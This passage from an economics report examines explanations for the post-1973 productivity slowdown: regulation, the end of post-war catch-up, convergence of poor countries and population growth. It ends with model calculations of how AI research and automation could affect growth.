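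The explanation's timing is based on a series of American laws passed around 1970. The National Environmental Policy Act took effect in 1970, the year of the Clean Air Act amendments and the Occupational Safety and Health Act. The Clean Water Act and the Consumer Product Safety Act followed in 1972. Viscusi, DeMuth and Burnley (1994), in *Health and Safety Regulation*, describe the decade as the start of a new wave of regulation, with new agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). These changes came some seventy years after growth at the frontier had stopped accelerating, so they can explain only the later deceleration.

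### Manufacturing in the 1970s

The economist Wayne Gray compared 450 American manufacturing industries between 1958 and 1978. Productivity grew much more slowly in the industries that OSHA and the EPA regulated more heavily, and Gray attributed about 30% of manufacturing's slowdown in the 1970s to these rules.

In the manufacturing figures given earlier, TFP growth fell by 0.87 percentage points between 1960–73 and 1974–85, and 30% of that is about 0.26 points. Manufacturing made up roughly a quarter of the economy and supplied materials to the rest of it, so these rules would have reduced national TFP growth by about 0.1 points. That effect is real but small compared with the total fall in national TFP growth, which was more than 1.5 points.

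Studies that add up what firms spend on compliance usually find a smaller effect, because this spending is a small share of total costs. They leave out delays, abandoned projects and managers' time. Comparisons between industries can capture those losses, but they can also count damage from the oil shocks as an effect of regulation, because the shocks hit many of the same industries.

### Counting pages of federal rules

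By far the largest estimate comes from *Federal regulation and aggregate economic growth* (Dawson and Seater, 2013), in which the federal rules added after 1949 appeared to have cut output growth by about two percentage points a year. Dawson and Seater measured regulation by the length of the Code of Federal Regulations, the annual compilation of all federal rules, which grew from 19,335 pages in 1949 to 134,261 in 2005. They estimated how output and TFP moved with the number of pages and with tax rates, allowing for delays.

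Bentley Coffey, Patrick McLaughlin and Pietro Peretto (2020) used RegData, a database that assigns federal rules to industries. It counts restrictive words such as "shall", "must" and "prohibited" in each part of the code, and a text-classification program estimates how likely that part is to concern each industry:

regulation of an industry = sum over all parts of the code of (restrictive words × probability that the part concerns the industry)

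A part of the regulations with 100 restrictive words and a 30% chance of concerning banks adds 30 to the banking index. Using data from 1977 to 2012, Coffey and colleagues estimated that regulation reduced output growth by 0.8 percentage points a year. They calculated that the economy would have been about 25% larger in 2012 if regulation had stayed at its 1980 level.

Small differences in growth compound into very large differences in income:

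income without the added rules = actual income × (1 + annual loss)^years

The table applies each estimate to current American output per head, roughly $90,000, assuming that the gap has stayed the same since the end of the period the estimate covers.

| Estimate | Period | Loss of growth (points a year) | Output without the added rules (actual = 1) | Implied output per head today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
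| Dawson and Seater, 2008 draft | 1949–2005 | 1.0 | 1.8 | $160,000 |
| Dawson and Seater, 2013 | 1949–2005 | 2.0 | 3.6 | $320,000 |
| Dawson, later update | 1949–2016 | 1.4 | 2.5 | $230,000 |
| Coffey and colleagues | 1977–2012 | 0.8 | 1.25 | $110,000 |

The multiple of 3.6 comes from Dawson and Seater's own estimate, quoted in the John Locke Foundation's *How big is big?*, that GDP in 2011 would have been $53.9 trillion instead of $15.1 trillion.

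The 2013 estimate is not credible. American GDP grew about sevenfold between 1949 and 2005, or 3.5% a year, and the estimate implies that it would otherwise have grown by 5.5% a year. Output per head would have grown by over 4% a year, compared with about 1.7% in the nineteenth century, when there were hardly any federal rules. No large country, however lightly regulated, has an income close to $320,000 per head.

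The estimates are also unstable. In the 2008 draft, Dawson and Seater put the loss at half the published figure. When Dawson (2020), in *Regulation and Productivity Growth*, extended the data to 2016, the estimated loss of TFP growth fell from 1.95 to about 1 percentage point a year. The pattern over time also changed. In the 2013 version, regulation's effect on productivity moved in the wrong direction for the theory during the 1970s slowdown, while in the update the damage grew from the mid-1960s to about 1980, as the theory requires. The earlier model estimated 23 parameters from 57 years of data, so it could easily have fitted chance features of the period. The update estimates 15 parameters from 68 years of data.

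Even the improved version implies, oddly, that if rules had stayed at their 1949 level, TFP growth would have risen sharply between the mid-1960s and 1980, despite two oil shocks and two severe recessions. It also fits poorly with the productivity slowdown of the 2000s, when the number of rules was growing slowly by historical standards. Dawson suggests that rules accumulated over decades may eventually have hurt productivity, but acknowledges that the model may not capture such an effect. Unless the delay is specified, a growing stock of rules could explain a slowdown at almost any date.

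Page counts have further problems. They grew fastest in percentage terms in the early 1950s, when productivity was booming. They omit state and local rules, and one page can matter far more than another. The choice of measure can also change the direction of the trend. Dawson and Seater note that an index of rules on entry, ownership and prices in seven industries fell by 66% between 1978 and 1998, while the federal code grew by 47%. The Cato Institute observes that GDP and the code both grew about sevenfold between 1949 and 2005, so a larger economy may need more rules. Dawson found no sign that productivity drove regulation, but the tests cannot rule out a third influence on both.

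The estimates are large partly because both studies start from Peretto's fully endogenous growth models, in which policy can permanently change the growth rate. In semi-endogenous theory, a fixed set of rules would permanently lower the level of income but not its growth rate.

The result differs when regulation is measured by the budgets of federal regulatory agencies. Tara Sinclair and Kathryn Vesey found no evidence that larger budgets slow growth or job creation, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Federal Regulations Impede Economic Growth?* (2013). Budgets are also a crude measure, since a rule that costs little to enforce can be expensive to obey.

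### New businesses and jobs

If accumulated rules make an economy rigid, fewer firms should start and fewer workers should move between employers. Both happened in America, where new workplaces fell from 13.7% of the total in 1980 to 11.7% just before the 2008 recession. Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2017), in *Is Regulation to Blame for the Decline in American Entrepreneurship?*, used RegData to test whether federal rules were responsible.

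They followed 75 industries from 1999 to 2013 and estimated:

rate of new workplaces = b × log(regulation) + industry effect + year effect

The industry effect removes lasting differences between industries, such as banks and restaurants, and the year effect removes anything that hit all industries at once, such as a recession. A negative b would mean that new workplaces became rarer in industries where rules multiplied faster. The estimate of b was not significantly different from zero, and the same test on job creation and job destruction gave no better support for the theory. Allowing for delays and for rules on an industry's suppliers and customers did not change this conclusion.

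Goldschlag and Tabarrok also compared the five manufacturing industries where regulation increased most to the five where it increased least. The index more than doubled in the first group and stayed flat in the second, but the rate of new workplaces followed a similar path in both.

This is better evidence than a single national series because it compares industries in the same year. But it covers only federal rules and starts a quarter of a century after the break of 1973. The year effects would also hide any damage that spread evenly across the economy, which is how a general hardening might work. The result weakens the claim that federal rules explain falling business turnover, but it does not directly test their effect on productivity, because a rule can make every firm in an industry less productive without changing how often firms open or close.

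### Construction

Construction is the strongest case for a large effect. Goolsbee and Syverson (2022), in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, find that construction productivity grew faster than the rest of the economy's in the 1950s and well into the 1960s, then fell for half a century. Output per worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. Capital per worker grew slightly faster in construction than elsewhere, so a lack of equipment does not explain the decline.

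The size of the fall in construction productivity depends on the price index used to adjust output for inflation. Construction prices and general prices both rose by about 2.4% a year between 1950 and 1969, but after 1970 construction prices rose by 5.5% a year and general prices by 3.4%. If statisticians had used general prices, construction productivity would have grown almost as fast as the whole economy's. The official index may miss improvements in buildings, some of which the rules required, such as better insulation and safer wiring.

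Goolsbee and Syverson therefore measured output by counting homes, which needs no price index. Builders completed 2.63 single-family houses per employee in the early 1990s and 2.35 in the late 2010s. Houses became larger, but even floor area per employee grew by only 0.5% a year, a quarter of the rate of economy-wide productivity growth. So the stagnation is real, though the estimate of a 40% fall may be too large.

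D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues (2026), in *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?*, trace homes built per worker back to 1900. The figure was flat until 1940, rose rapidly after the war and fell sharply after 1970. The postwar rise shows that home building is not naturally resistant to progress. They argue that local land-use rules keep building firms small by making large projects hard to get approved, and that small firms gain less from mass production and have less reason to invest in new methods. Car makers, with no such limit on their size, raised output from 4.8 cars per employee in 1939 to about 25 in 2020, according to the NBER's *The Stagnation of US Construction Productivity*.

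Places with stricter land-use rules have smaller and less productive building firms. D'Amico and colleagues calculate that American homebuilders would be about 60% more productive if their sizes matched those of manufacturers. This assumes that half of the link between size and productivity is causal, which is a guess. Able builders also grow larger, so the causal share could be much smaller. Goolsbee and Syverson found that states with more productive builders did not gain a larger share of the country's construction, which land-use rules could also explain.

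The effect on the national slowdown is noticeable but limited. Goolsbee and Syverson calculate that if construction productivity had grown by 1% a year after 1970 instead of falling by 1%, growth in American output per hour would have been 0.18 percentage points higher. That is about a tenth of the drop in growth after 1973, and regulation caused only part of construction's shortfall. A 60% gain in productivity over fifty years is 0.9% a year, which would have added less than 0.1 of a point to national growth even if it applied to all construction.

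Andrew Foerster and colleagues, cited by D'Amico and colleagues, estimate a much larger loss from slow productivity growth in construction, 0.75 percentage points of GDP growth a year. Their figure is larger partly because other industries use buildings as capital, so expensive construction discourages investment throughout the economy. But it covers all the weakness in construction, whatever the cause. Construction productivity also fell in 16 of the 29 countries with comparable data for 1996–2019. These countries have very different planning systems, so American land-use rules cannot be the whole explanation.

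### Nuclear power

The cost of American nuclear plants rose several times over for reactors begun from the late 1960s onwards. Regulators kept changing safety requirements during construction, so builders had to redesign and replace finished work. In 1971 a federal court ruling on the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland also required licensing to include a full environmental review. Requirements tightened again after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but costs had already been climbing steeply for years.

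Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) compared the construction costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose much more slowly in most of the other countries than in America, and in South Korea they fell. Reactors therefore do not have to become more expensive to build over time. South Korea also had safety rules, but it built a series of similar reactors with an experienced workforce, while American utilities ordered many different designs from many contractors.

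The effects of regulation and poor management on nuclear construction costs are hard to separate, because changing rules make it difficult to repeat a design. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that indirect costs such as supervision and engineering made up more than half of the increase in American nuclear construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules explained only part of the rise in the cost of containment buildings, the structures that enclose the reactor.

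Even very cheap reactors would have had a limited effect on growth by the usual calculation. In the early 1980s, electricity sales were about 4% of American GDP, roughly twice their share today. At that earlier share, if nuclear power had halved the price of all electricity over twenty years, the direct saving would have been 2% of GDP, or 0.1 of a percentage point of growth a year. The gain would be larger if abundant electricity had created new industries, as Hall assumes in his argument about energy use per head.

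### Why other countries slowed too

Regulations differ greatly between countries, but nearly all rich countries slowed within a few years of 1973. American laws did not apply to factories in Japan or Italy. If regulation had been the main cause, lightly regulated countries should have avoided the slowdown, or at least slowed later.

One reply is that similar rules spread at similar times. Japan's parliament passed fourteen pollution laws in 1970, France created an environment ministry in 1971, and Britain and West Germany passed major laws on workplace safety and air pollution in 1974. Rich countries had similar problems after decades of industrial growth and copied one another's solutions. Regulation could therefore be a common cause of the slowdown, but the theory is harder to test because the rules arrived at the same time as expensive oil and the end of easy catch-up.

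The timing of regulation fits the slowdown poorly. A law passed in 1974 could not have reduced productivity growth that year by much, since firms usually have years to comply. The timing of land-use rules fits even less well. Britain put nearly all development under planning control in 1947, and its economy then grew faster for 25 years than it had between the wars. Tight planning may have made Britain poorer than it would otherwise have been, but it did not produce a slowdown at the time.

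Another reply is that regulation slowed technological progress in the United States, and growth then slowed abroad because other countries had less new technology to copy. That should have taken years, particularly in countries that still had a backlog of American methods to adopt. But Western Europe and Japan slowed at almost the same time as the United States.

Regulation probably explains more about differences in income between countries than about the slowdown they shared. In a study that Goldschlag and Tabarrok cite, starting a simple firm cost 460% of annual output per head in the Dominican Republic and 0.5% in the United States. Differences of that size could keep a country poor for generations, but they are far larger than any change in American rules since 1949.

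### Benefits that GDP leaves out

Some of the lost output went toward benefits that GDP does not count. If a factory spends $1 million on filters, its measured productivity falls, while the longer lives of people downwind add almost nothing to GDP. Cleaner air can raise output a little by keeping workers healthy, but GDP leaves out most of its value.

In 1997 the EPA estimated that the Clean Air Act had produced benefits worth $22 trillion between 1970 and 1990, in 1990 prices, at a cost of about $0.5 trillion. Its estimates of the benefits ranged from $5.6 trillion to $49 trillion. It calculated that cleaner air prevented about 205,000 early deaths in 1990 alone. The agency was assessing its own work, and the total depends heavily on the value it assigned to each life.

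Spread over twenty years, even the lowest figure comes to $280 billion a year, nearly 5% of GDP in 1990. If the benefits rose steadily from nothing in 1970 to that level in 1990, counting them would have added roughly a quarter of a percentage point a year to growth. The central figure would have added nearly a point, as much as some of the larger estimates of how much all federal regulation slowed growth. A broader measure of living standards would therefore show a milder slowdown in the 1970s than GDP does.

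## Comparisons between countries: the end of post-war catch-up

In 1950 an hour of work in Germany, Italy or Japan produced at most about a third of what it produced in the United States. Two world wars and a depression had widened the gap, so firms there had unusually many American machines and methods to adopt. In Angus Maddison's *The World Economy* (2001), output per hour in twelve West European countries falls from 61% of the American level in 1913 to 44% in 1950, then rises to 68% by 1973. Therefore 17 of the 24 percentage points gained after 1950 recovered ground lost since 1913. Japan had reached only 21% in 1913, so most of its rise from 16% in 1950 to 49% in 1973 was a new gain.

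A gap alone does not produce fast growth. In *Shares of the Rich and the Rest in the World Economy*, Maddison also credits American aid, freer trade, and governments that kept demand and employment high. Japan had a well-educated workforce that could move from war production to civilian industry. Between 1950 and 1973, its stock of machinery per head more than quadrupled, and its exports per head rose from $42 to $875 in 1990 prices.

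### The catch-up equation

Economists often describe catch-up with a simple equation:

growth of a country = growth of the frontier + c × ln(frontier income ÷ the country's income)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and c is the speed at which the gap closes. If c is 2% a year, a country at 40% of frontier income grows 1.8 percentage points faster than the frontier, because ln(1 ÷ 0.4) is 0.92. At 75% of frontier income, it grows only 0.6 points faster. If the frontier grows by 2% a year, the country's growth would slow from 3.8% to 2.6% simply because its income had moved closer to the frontier.

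Robert Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin found that incomes in American states converged at about 2% a year, and this rate became the usual benchmark. At that rate, half of the gap closes in 35 years. Post-war figures for output per hour show the pattern clearly.

| Country | Level in 1950 (US = 100) | Level in 1973 (US = 100) | Growth 1950–73 (% a year) | Growth 1973–90 (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
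| Japan | 16 | 49 | 7.7 | 3.0 |
| Germany | 32 | 62 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| Italy | 35 | 67 | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| France | 46 | 76 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| Britain | 63 | 67 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Canada | 82 | 83 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| United States | 100 | 100 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

Before 1973, the countries furthest behind generally grew fastest. Western Europe closed about 3.4% of its remaining gap with the United States each year, well above the benchmark. At that speed, it would have grown 1.0 percentage point faster than the United States in 1973–90, and it actually grew 0.9 points faster. Catch-up therefore continued at nearly the same speed, but with a smaller gap left to close. Growth in West European output per hour fell by 2.4 points between the two periods. The smaller gap accounts for a little over 1 point of that fall, and the American slowdown accounts for the rest.

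Catch-up cannot explain why the change was so sudden. In the equation, Western Europe's growth lead over the United States shrinks smoothly, from 2.8 percentage points in 1950 to 1.3 in 1973. Canada had almost exactly the same gap with the United States in 1973 as in 1950, yet its growth fell by nearly 2 percentage points. A shock that hit all the rich countries at once, such as the rise in oil prices, fits the timing better.

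Japan slowed by more than the equation implies. Its TFP growth fell from 5.1% a year in 1950–73 to 0.6% in 1973–2003, about the same as America's. Maddison argues that by then Japan was closer to the frontier and had invested so heavily that further investment yielded little.

Output per head in Western Europe stopped catching up much earlier than output per hour. Output per head was 68% of the American level in 1973 and 69% in both 1990 and 2003. Europeans were working less, either by choice or because of unemployment. Annual hours worked per head of population fell from 750 to 701 in Western Europe between 1973 and 1990, while they rose from 704 to 771 in America. The apparent end of technological catch-up in GWP figures is therefore partly a difference in working time.

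Productivity catch-up ended later, before the gap had closed. *Does Disappointing European Productivity Growth Reflect a Slowing Trend?* (Inklaar and Fernald, 2020) finds that European TFP stopped converging on the American level after the mid-1990s and in some cases began to fall further behind. Countries thus seem to approach different long-run levels of productivity, depending on their institutions and policies.

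### The world slowdown by region

Maddison's GDP totals show how much of the fall in world growth came from each region. In the table below, each region's contribution to world growth is its share of the increase in world output multiplied by the world growth rate. The first period starts in 1950 because Maddison's tables have no figures for 1960, but world growth was nearly as fast in the 1950s as in the 1960s.

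| Region | 1950–73 (points a year) | 1973–90 (points a year) | 1990–2003 (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 1.24 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Japan | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Soviet Union and Eastern Europe | 0.63 | 0.17 | −0.07 |
| United States | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Latin America | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| China | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| India | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Other countries | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
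| World | 4.90 | 3.15 | 3.21 |

World growth fell by 1.75 points between the first two periods. Western Europe and Japan account for half of that fall, but part of their slowdown came from slower population growth and slower progress at the frontier. Comparing their growth with America's gives a measure of the catch-up growth they lost. Output per head in Western Europe grew 1.6 points a year faster than in America in the first period, but barely faster in the second. Japan's lead fell from 5.6 points to 1.0. Together, these declines explain about a third of the fall in world growth. The share is about a quarter if the comparison uses output per hour, and about two fifths if it uses output per head and gives Japan the weight it had reached by 1973. The end of catch-up in these countries was therefore a major cause of the world slowdown, but probably explains less than half of it.

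The United States accounted for another 0.3 points of the fall in world growth, which the end of catch-up cannot explain. The Soviet bloc and Latin America together accounted for nearly 0.7 points, almost two fifths of the total, though they still had plenty of American technology left to adopt. In 1973, output per head was 36% of the American level in the Soviet Union and 27% in Latin America. With c at 2%, Latin America should have grown 2.6 points faster than the United States. Instead, its output per head fell to 22% of the American level by 1990.

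A calculation for the whole world supports the same conclusion. If c is 2% everywhere and each region is weighted by its output, the income gaps of 1950 would have made the average region grow 2.1 percentage points faster than the frontier. This figure had fallen only to 1.8 points by 1973, and it was 2.2 in 2001. Regional averages hide some differences within regions, but the world clearly did not run out of technology to copy. The countries that had been best at copying had used up much of their scope for it, and most of the others could not yet copy as well.

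### Poor countries since the 1990s

For decades, economists found no general tendency for poor countries to grow faster than rich ones. They found catch-up only in statistical models that adjusted for differences in schooling, investment and policy, a pattern called conditional convergence. Unconditional convergence means that poor countries grow faster on average without these adjustments.

Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian (2021), in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*, estimated the catch-up equation for every starting year from 1960 to 2010. They found either divergence or no clear pattern in growth measured from years before the mid-1990s. From later starting years, poorer countries grew significantly faster than richer ones in all three datasets. American income per head was 17 times India's in 1950 and nearly 30 times in 1990, but only 9 times in 2017.

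The improvement came mainly from poorer countries. Compared with earlier decades, average growth rose by nearly 1 percentage point in low-income countries and 1.5 points in middle-income ones, while it fell by about half a point in rich ones. The share of low-income countries with negative average growth also fell, from 42% in the 1980s to 16% in the 2000s and 2010s.

Even so, catch-up was slow. Patel and colleagues estimate the convergence rate, c, at 0.4% a year for 2000–19. At that rate, a typical poor country would need about 170 years to close half of its gap with the frontier. A country at a tenth of frontier income would grow about 1 percentage point a year faster than the frontier, compared with 4.6 points at the benchmark speed.

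*Converging to Convergence* (Kremer, Willis and You, 2021) reached similar results by comparing growth over successive ten-year periods. Countries' incomes diverged at a rate of 0.5% a year in 1985–95 and converged at 0.7% a year in 2005–15. The richest quarter of countries grew fastest in the 1980s but slowest after 2000. Among the richest 40% of countries, by contrast, catch-up was strong from 1965 to 1995 but had stopped by the latest decade studied. Catch-up therefore moved from countries that were already fairly rich to countries that were still poor.

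Acemoglu and Molina (2022), in *Comment*, dispute that the process of convergence changed. They allow for permanent differences in what influences each country's growth, which in effect gives each country its own long-run income level. On this basis, more than 88% of countries were converging towards their own levels, at a fairly stable speed from decade to decade. They argue that the apparent switch from divergence to convergence comes from leaving these differences out.

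Kremer and colleagues reply that this approach removes the differences they want to study. When they let the lasting influences on each country's growth vary by decade, these influences become more alike across countries after 1990, just as policies and schooling did. The dispute matters for forecasts because a country whose long-run income level is fixed and low will stop catching up far short of the frontier. It matters less for explaining past world growth, since both sides accept that poorer countries grew faster than richer ones after 2000.

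Convergence between countries is also a poor guide to who gained within them. *Growing Pains?*, another comment on the study, points out that inequality within countries rose over the same period.

Catch-up may already have weakened. According to a column carried by Today in the Markets, countries' incomes were essentially unrelated to their growth from 2015 to 2022, and poorer countries grew more slowly than richer ones after 2019. The column suggests that the pandemic may have hurt poor countries more because they could afford less support for their economies, or that the convergence of the 2000s may have been a one-time gain from bringing more workers into the global labour market. Data ending in 2022 are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations. But world growth stayed below 3% in 2025, and the World Bank expects slower growth in 2026, so there is no sign of catch-up strong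 enough to raise world growth.

### Why China and India did not restore the growth of the 1960s

China's output grew by 8.6% a year from 1990 to 2003 and India's by 5.7%, yet the world economy grew little faster than in 1973–90, mainly because both countries started small. In 1973 they together produced less than 8% of world output, while Western Europe and Japan produced 33%. Growth in Western Europe and Japan then slowed by almost 3 percentage points. To offset that immediately, growth in China and India would have had to rise by about 12 points.

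As they grew, they made up much of the loss. Their combined contribution to world growth rose by nearly 0.9 points, from less than 0.4 points a year in 1950–73 to 1.2 in 1990–2003. But between the same two periods the contribution of Western Europe and Japan fell by 1.2 points, that of the Soviet bloc by 0.7, and that of the United States and Latin America together by nearly 0.6.

In 2003 rich countries still produced half of the world's output, and their growth since 1990 had averaged 2.3% a year. For the world to grow by 5% a year, the other half would have needed to grow by nearly 8%, almost as fast as China. That half grew by 4.2%. China has since become a much larger part of the world economy, but its growth has slowed as it has narrowed the gap with rich countries. At market exchange rates, Chinese and Indian growth raises the world rate by less than it does in Maddison's figures.

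These weights also explain a disagreement over which period was best for poor countries. David Oks and Henry Williams have described 1950–80 as the golden age of development, when the world economy boomed. *Economic development is doing OK*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, argues that the golden age is instead the decades since 1990, because poor countries then began to catch up. Studies of convergence count each country once, so China influences the result no more than a small country does, whereas GWP weights each country by its output. World growth can therefore be slower in a period when more countries are catching up.

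### Population growth and income growth

Countries with faster population growth have not grown richer faster, as might be expected if more people produce more ideas. According to Maddison's *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003), Africa's population grew by 2.7% a year from 1973 to 2001, but its output per head grew by only 0.2%. In Western Europe the figures were 0.3% and 1.9%, and in China 1.3% and 5.3%. Across eleven countries and regions that cover the world, the correlation between the two growth rates was about 0.1 in this period and −0.5 in 1950–73. Eleven observations are too few for a precise estimate, but they show no sign of a benefit from faster national population growth.

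The catch-up equation shows why this does not refute the population theory. Because ideas cross borders, the worldwide number of researchers affects the growth of the frontier, which is the same for every country in the equation and so cancels out when countries are compared. Suppose one country grows 4 points faster than the frontier and another 1 point slower. The difference between them is 5 points whether the frontier grows by 1% or 3%. Comparing countries can reveal what helps them use existing ideas, but not what determines how quickly new ideas appear.

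Falling fertility can even raise a country's growth at first. The calculation starts from an identity:

output per head = output per worker × share of the population in work

A fall in births raises the share of the population in work for a time, as Vollrath found in America when the baby boomers reached working age. In 1998, David Bloom and Jeffrey Williamson studied this effect, known as the demographic dividend, in East Asia. South Korea's share in work rose from 33% in 1973 to 42% in 1990, according to *The World Economy*. That added about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth in output per head, out of a total of nearly 7%. China's share rose from 41% to 50%, which added about 1.2 points. These figures overstate the effect of lower fertility, because the share in work also depends on how many women take paid jobs and how many people are unemployed.

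The demographic dividend is consistent with the theory that fewer births eventually mean fewer ideas, because a fall in births immediately reduces the number of children to support but takes decades to reduce the number of researchers. A country could therefore grow faster for a generation after its fertility fell, even if lower fertility everywhere was slowing technological progress at the frontier.

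For the same reason, comparisons between modern countries cannot support the population theory either. Kremer's comparison of isolated societies is more informative, because ideas could not cross between them. For the modern world, the relevant figure is population growth in the countries that produce new ideas. Maddison's group of rich countries (Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan) did most of the frontier research in the post-war decades. Its population grew by 1.0% a year in 1950–73 and by 0.6% in 1973–90, a much smaller slowdown than the later fall in world population growth would suggest. With β at 3, a fall of 0.4 percentage points would eventually lower annual growth in output per head by about 0.14 points, with most of the effect coming after 1990.

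## Model simulations: what AI researchers would change under each explanation

Under the demographic explanation, growth stopped accelerating because extra output no longer led to extra researchers. AI could restore that link, since money can buy the computing power to run more AI systems. Davidson argues that this link should make growth accelerate again, as it did before about 1880.

Davidson calls growth above 30% a year explosive. At 30%, the world economy would double every 2.6 years. Erdil and Besiroglu think the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century are about even. They report that Davidson tentatively puts the odds at 30% if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Davidson also cites an earlier survey in which all the growth experts thought it 90% likely that output per head would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. But the survey did not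 prompt them to think about AI or show them how growth had accelerated in earlier centuries.

### AI that works only in research

The equations used earlier for people and ideas also show when AI would make growth accelerate. Suppose that AI does research and nothing else, that a fixed share of output pays for it, and that the human workforce is constant. Output is then proportional to A^σ, where A is the stock of ideas, and so is the number of AI researchers. This gives:

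growth rate of A ∝ A^(λσ − β)

Growth accelerates only if λσ exceeds β. The examples here are original calculations with λ and σ set to 1. With the economy-wide β of 3, each doubling of the stock of ideas cuts its growth rate by 75%. With the β for computer chips, 0.2, each doubling raises the growth rate by 74%.

If the economy-wide estimate is right, AI researchers bought with output would not be enough to make growth accelerate. Before the demographic transition, extra output supported extra farmers and builders as well as extra inventors, and AI that only does research would replace only the inventors. With the human workforce growing by 1% a year, such AI would still raise long-run growth in output per head from 0.33% to 0.5% a year. If the workforce stopped growing, growth would fade to zero with or without AI.

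A large one-time increase in research could still look like acceleration for years. Suppose AI multiplied research effort tenfold overnight, and effort otherwise kept growing by 3% a year, just enough to sustain 1% growth in ideas when β is 3.

| Years after AI arrives | Growth of ideas (% a year) | Output per head (without AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 1.49 |
| 25 | 1.7 | 1.79 |
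| 50 | 1.3 | 2.00 |
| Long run | 1.0 | 2.15 |

If ideas are getting harder to find, a one-time tenfold increase in research from AI would eventually make people about twice as rich as they would otherwise have been. Most of the gain would come in the first 25 years.

The low β for chips matters mainly because AI runs on chips. Research that makes chips cheaper lets a fixed budget buy more AI researchers, so chip progress could accelerate even if research spending never rose. Chip density is a reasonable measure of progress for this purpose, because the number of AI researchers depends on how many computations a dollar buys, not on how useful consumers find those computations. But new chips need factories and months of testing, whose costs do not fall as fast. Faster chip progress also need not speed up the whole economy, since computing's share of value added has stayed small despite past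 progress.

### Machines that also replace workers

Growth accelerates more easily if machines can do production work too. Output then buys more machines, which produce more output and do more research. The condition becomes the one that applied to farming economies:

λσ/(1 − α) > β

Here 1 − α is the share of whatever machines cannot reproduce, such as land and minerals. At a β of 3, growth accelerates if that share is below one third. Under the earlier formula for hyperbolic growth, the output of an economy growing at 3% a year would become infinite in 48 years if the share were one tenth and in 133 years if it were one quarter. These figures assume that the stock of machines keeps pace with output, which would become impossible as growth sped up, but they show how strongly the timing depends on the share.

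Erdil and Besiroglu use the same condition in another form. They use Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 0.32 for λ/β in the American economy. Growth then accelerates if doubling all the machines, including AI workers, raises output by a factor of at least 2^0.68, or about 1.6. They conclude that AI able to replace workers would probably cause acceleration even though ideas are getting harder to find.

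*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) objects that such models are fragile, because a small change in the returns to machines can make finite growth explosive. That criticism applies to simple models that leave out new ideas, in which steady growth requires α to be exactly 1. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth accelerates at any α above 0.68, so acceleration doesn't depend on α having one exact value.

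A better objection in the same essay is that returns to research may fall below 0.32 once AI researchers are abundant, since many of them might do the same work. If λ fell to 0.25 while β stayed at 3, growth would accelerate only if fixed inputs took less than 8% of output. Another objection in the essay is that gains in one product do not carry over to others. A pizzeria may keep getting better at making pizza, but people eventually want hamburgers instead. This resembles the fully endogenous theories, in which research spreads over a growing number of products. In those theories, AI would still accelerate growth if the number of researchers rose faster than the number of products. That seems likely if population limits the number of products, because with AI, population would no longer limit the number of researchers.

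Erdil and Besiroglu also have an argument that needs no new ideas at all. If AI workers are cheap enough, an economy can grow very fast just by building more of them. In their model, growth exceeds 30% a year if

cost of an AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. At 20%, the limit is about $15,000. They estimate the actual cost by assuming that AI software could match the efficiency of the human brain. A common guess is that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, or about 3 × 10^22 a year. A dollar's worth of hardware performs 2 × 10^18 a year, so a computer as powerful as a brain costs about $15,000.

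That is almost exactly the limit, so the result depends on an uncertain estimate of the brain's computing power. If an AI worker cost ten times as much, the same model would give growth of about 6% a year. Growth would still be faster than the world's in the 1960s, but it would not accelerate.

### Weak links in production

Because of Baumol's cost disease, the share of income going to tasks machines cannot do may not stay small. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones included this effect in a 2019 model of AI in which machines take over more tasks each year. They showed that growth can stay steady even when machines do nearly everything, because the few remaining tasks limit output. But growth could become explosive if AI took over all production and research.

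Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use American data to estimate how strong this effect is. In their model, the economy produces output by combining a large number of tasks, each of which people or machines can do:

output of a task = machine productivity × machines + worker productivity × workers

Firms use whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution, e, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3, based on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. At any value below 1, even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that earn a share s of income, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

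(1/(1 − s))^(e/(1 − e))

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 1%. Jones and Tonetti assume that all the work a person can do at a computer earns about a third of income. Making all that work infinitely productive would raise output by just under 20% if e is 0.3, by 50% if e is 0.5, and by almost 240% if e is 0.75.

These gains are probably too low, because the formula leaves displaced workers idle. In Jones and Tonetti's example, half of all labour income comes from work at computers. If the people who did that work moved to other jobs and doubled the labour available there, output would rise by nearly half with e at 0.3, by this report's own calculation. This assumes that programmers and accountants could become equally good nurses and electricians, so the true gain is probably between the formula's figure and this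 one.

### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti then estimated how much past growth depended on machines taking over more tasks. They divide TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of workers)

The baseline covers workers getting better at their tasks and all other sources of productivity. In American private business since 1950, total factor productivity has grown by 1.2% a year and capital's share of income has averaged 35%. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. Weighted by capital's share, that difference accounts for all of the productivity growth and leaves the baseline slightly negative.

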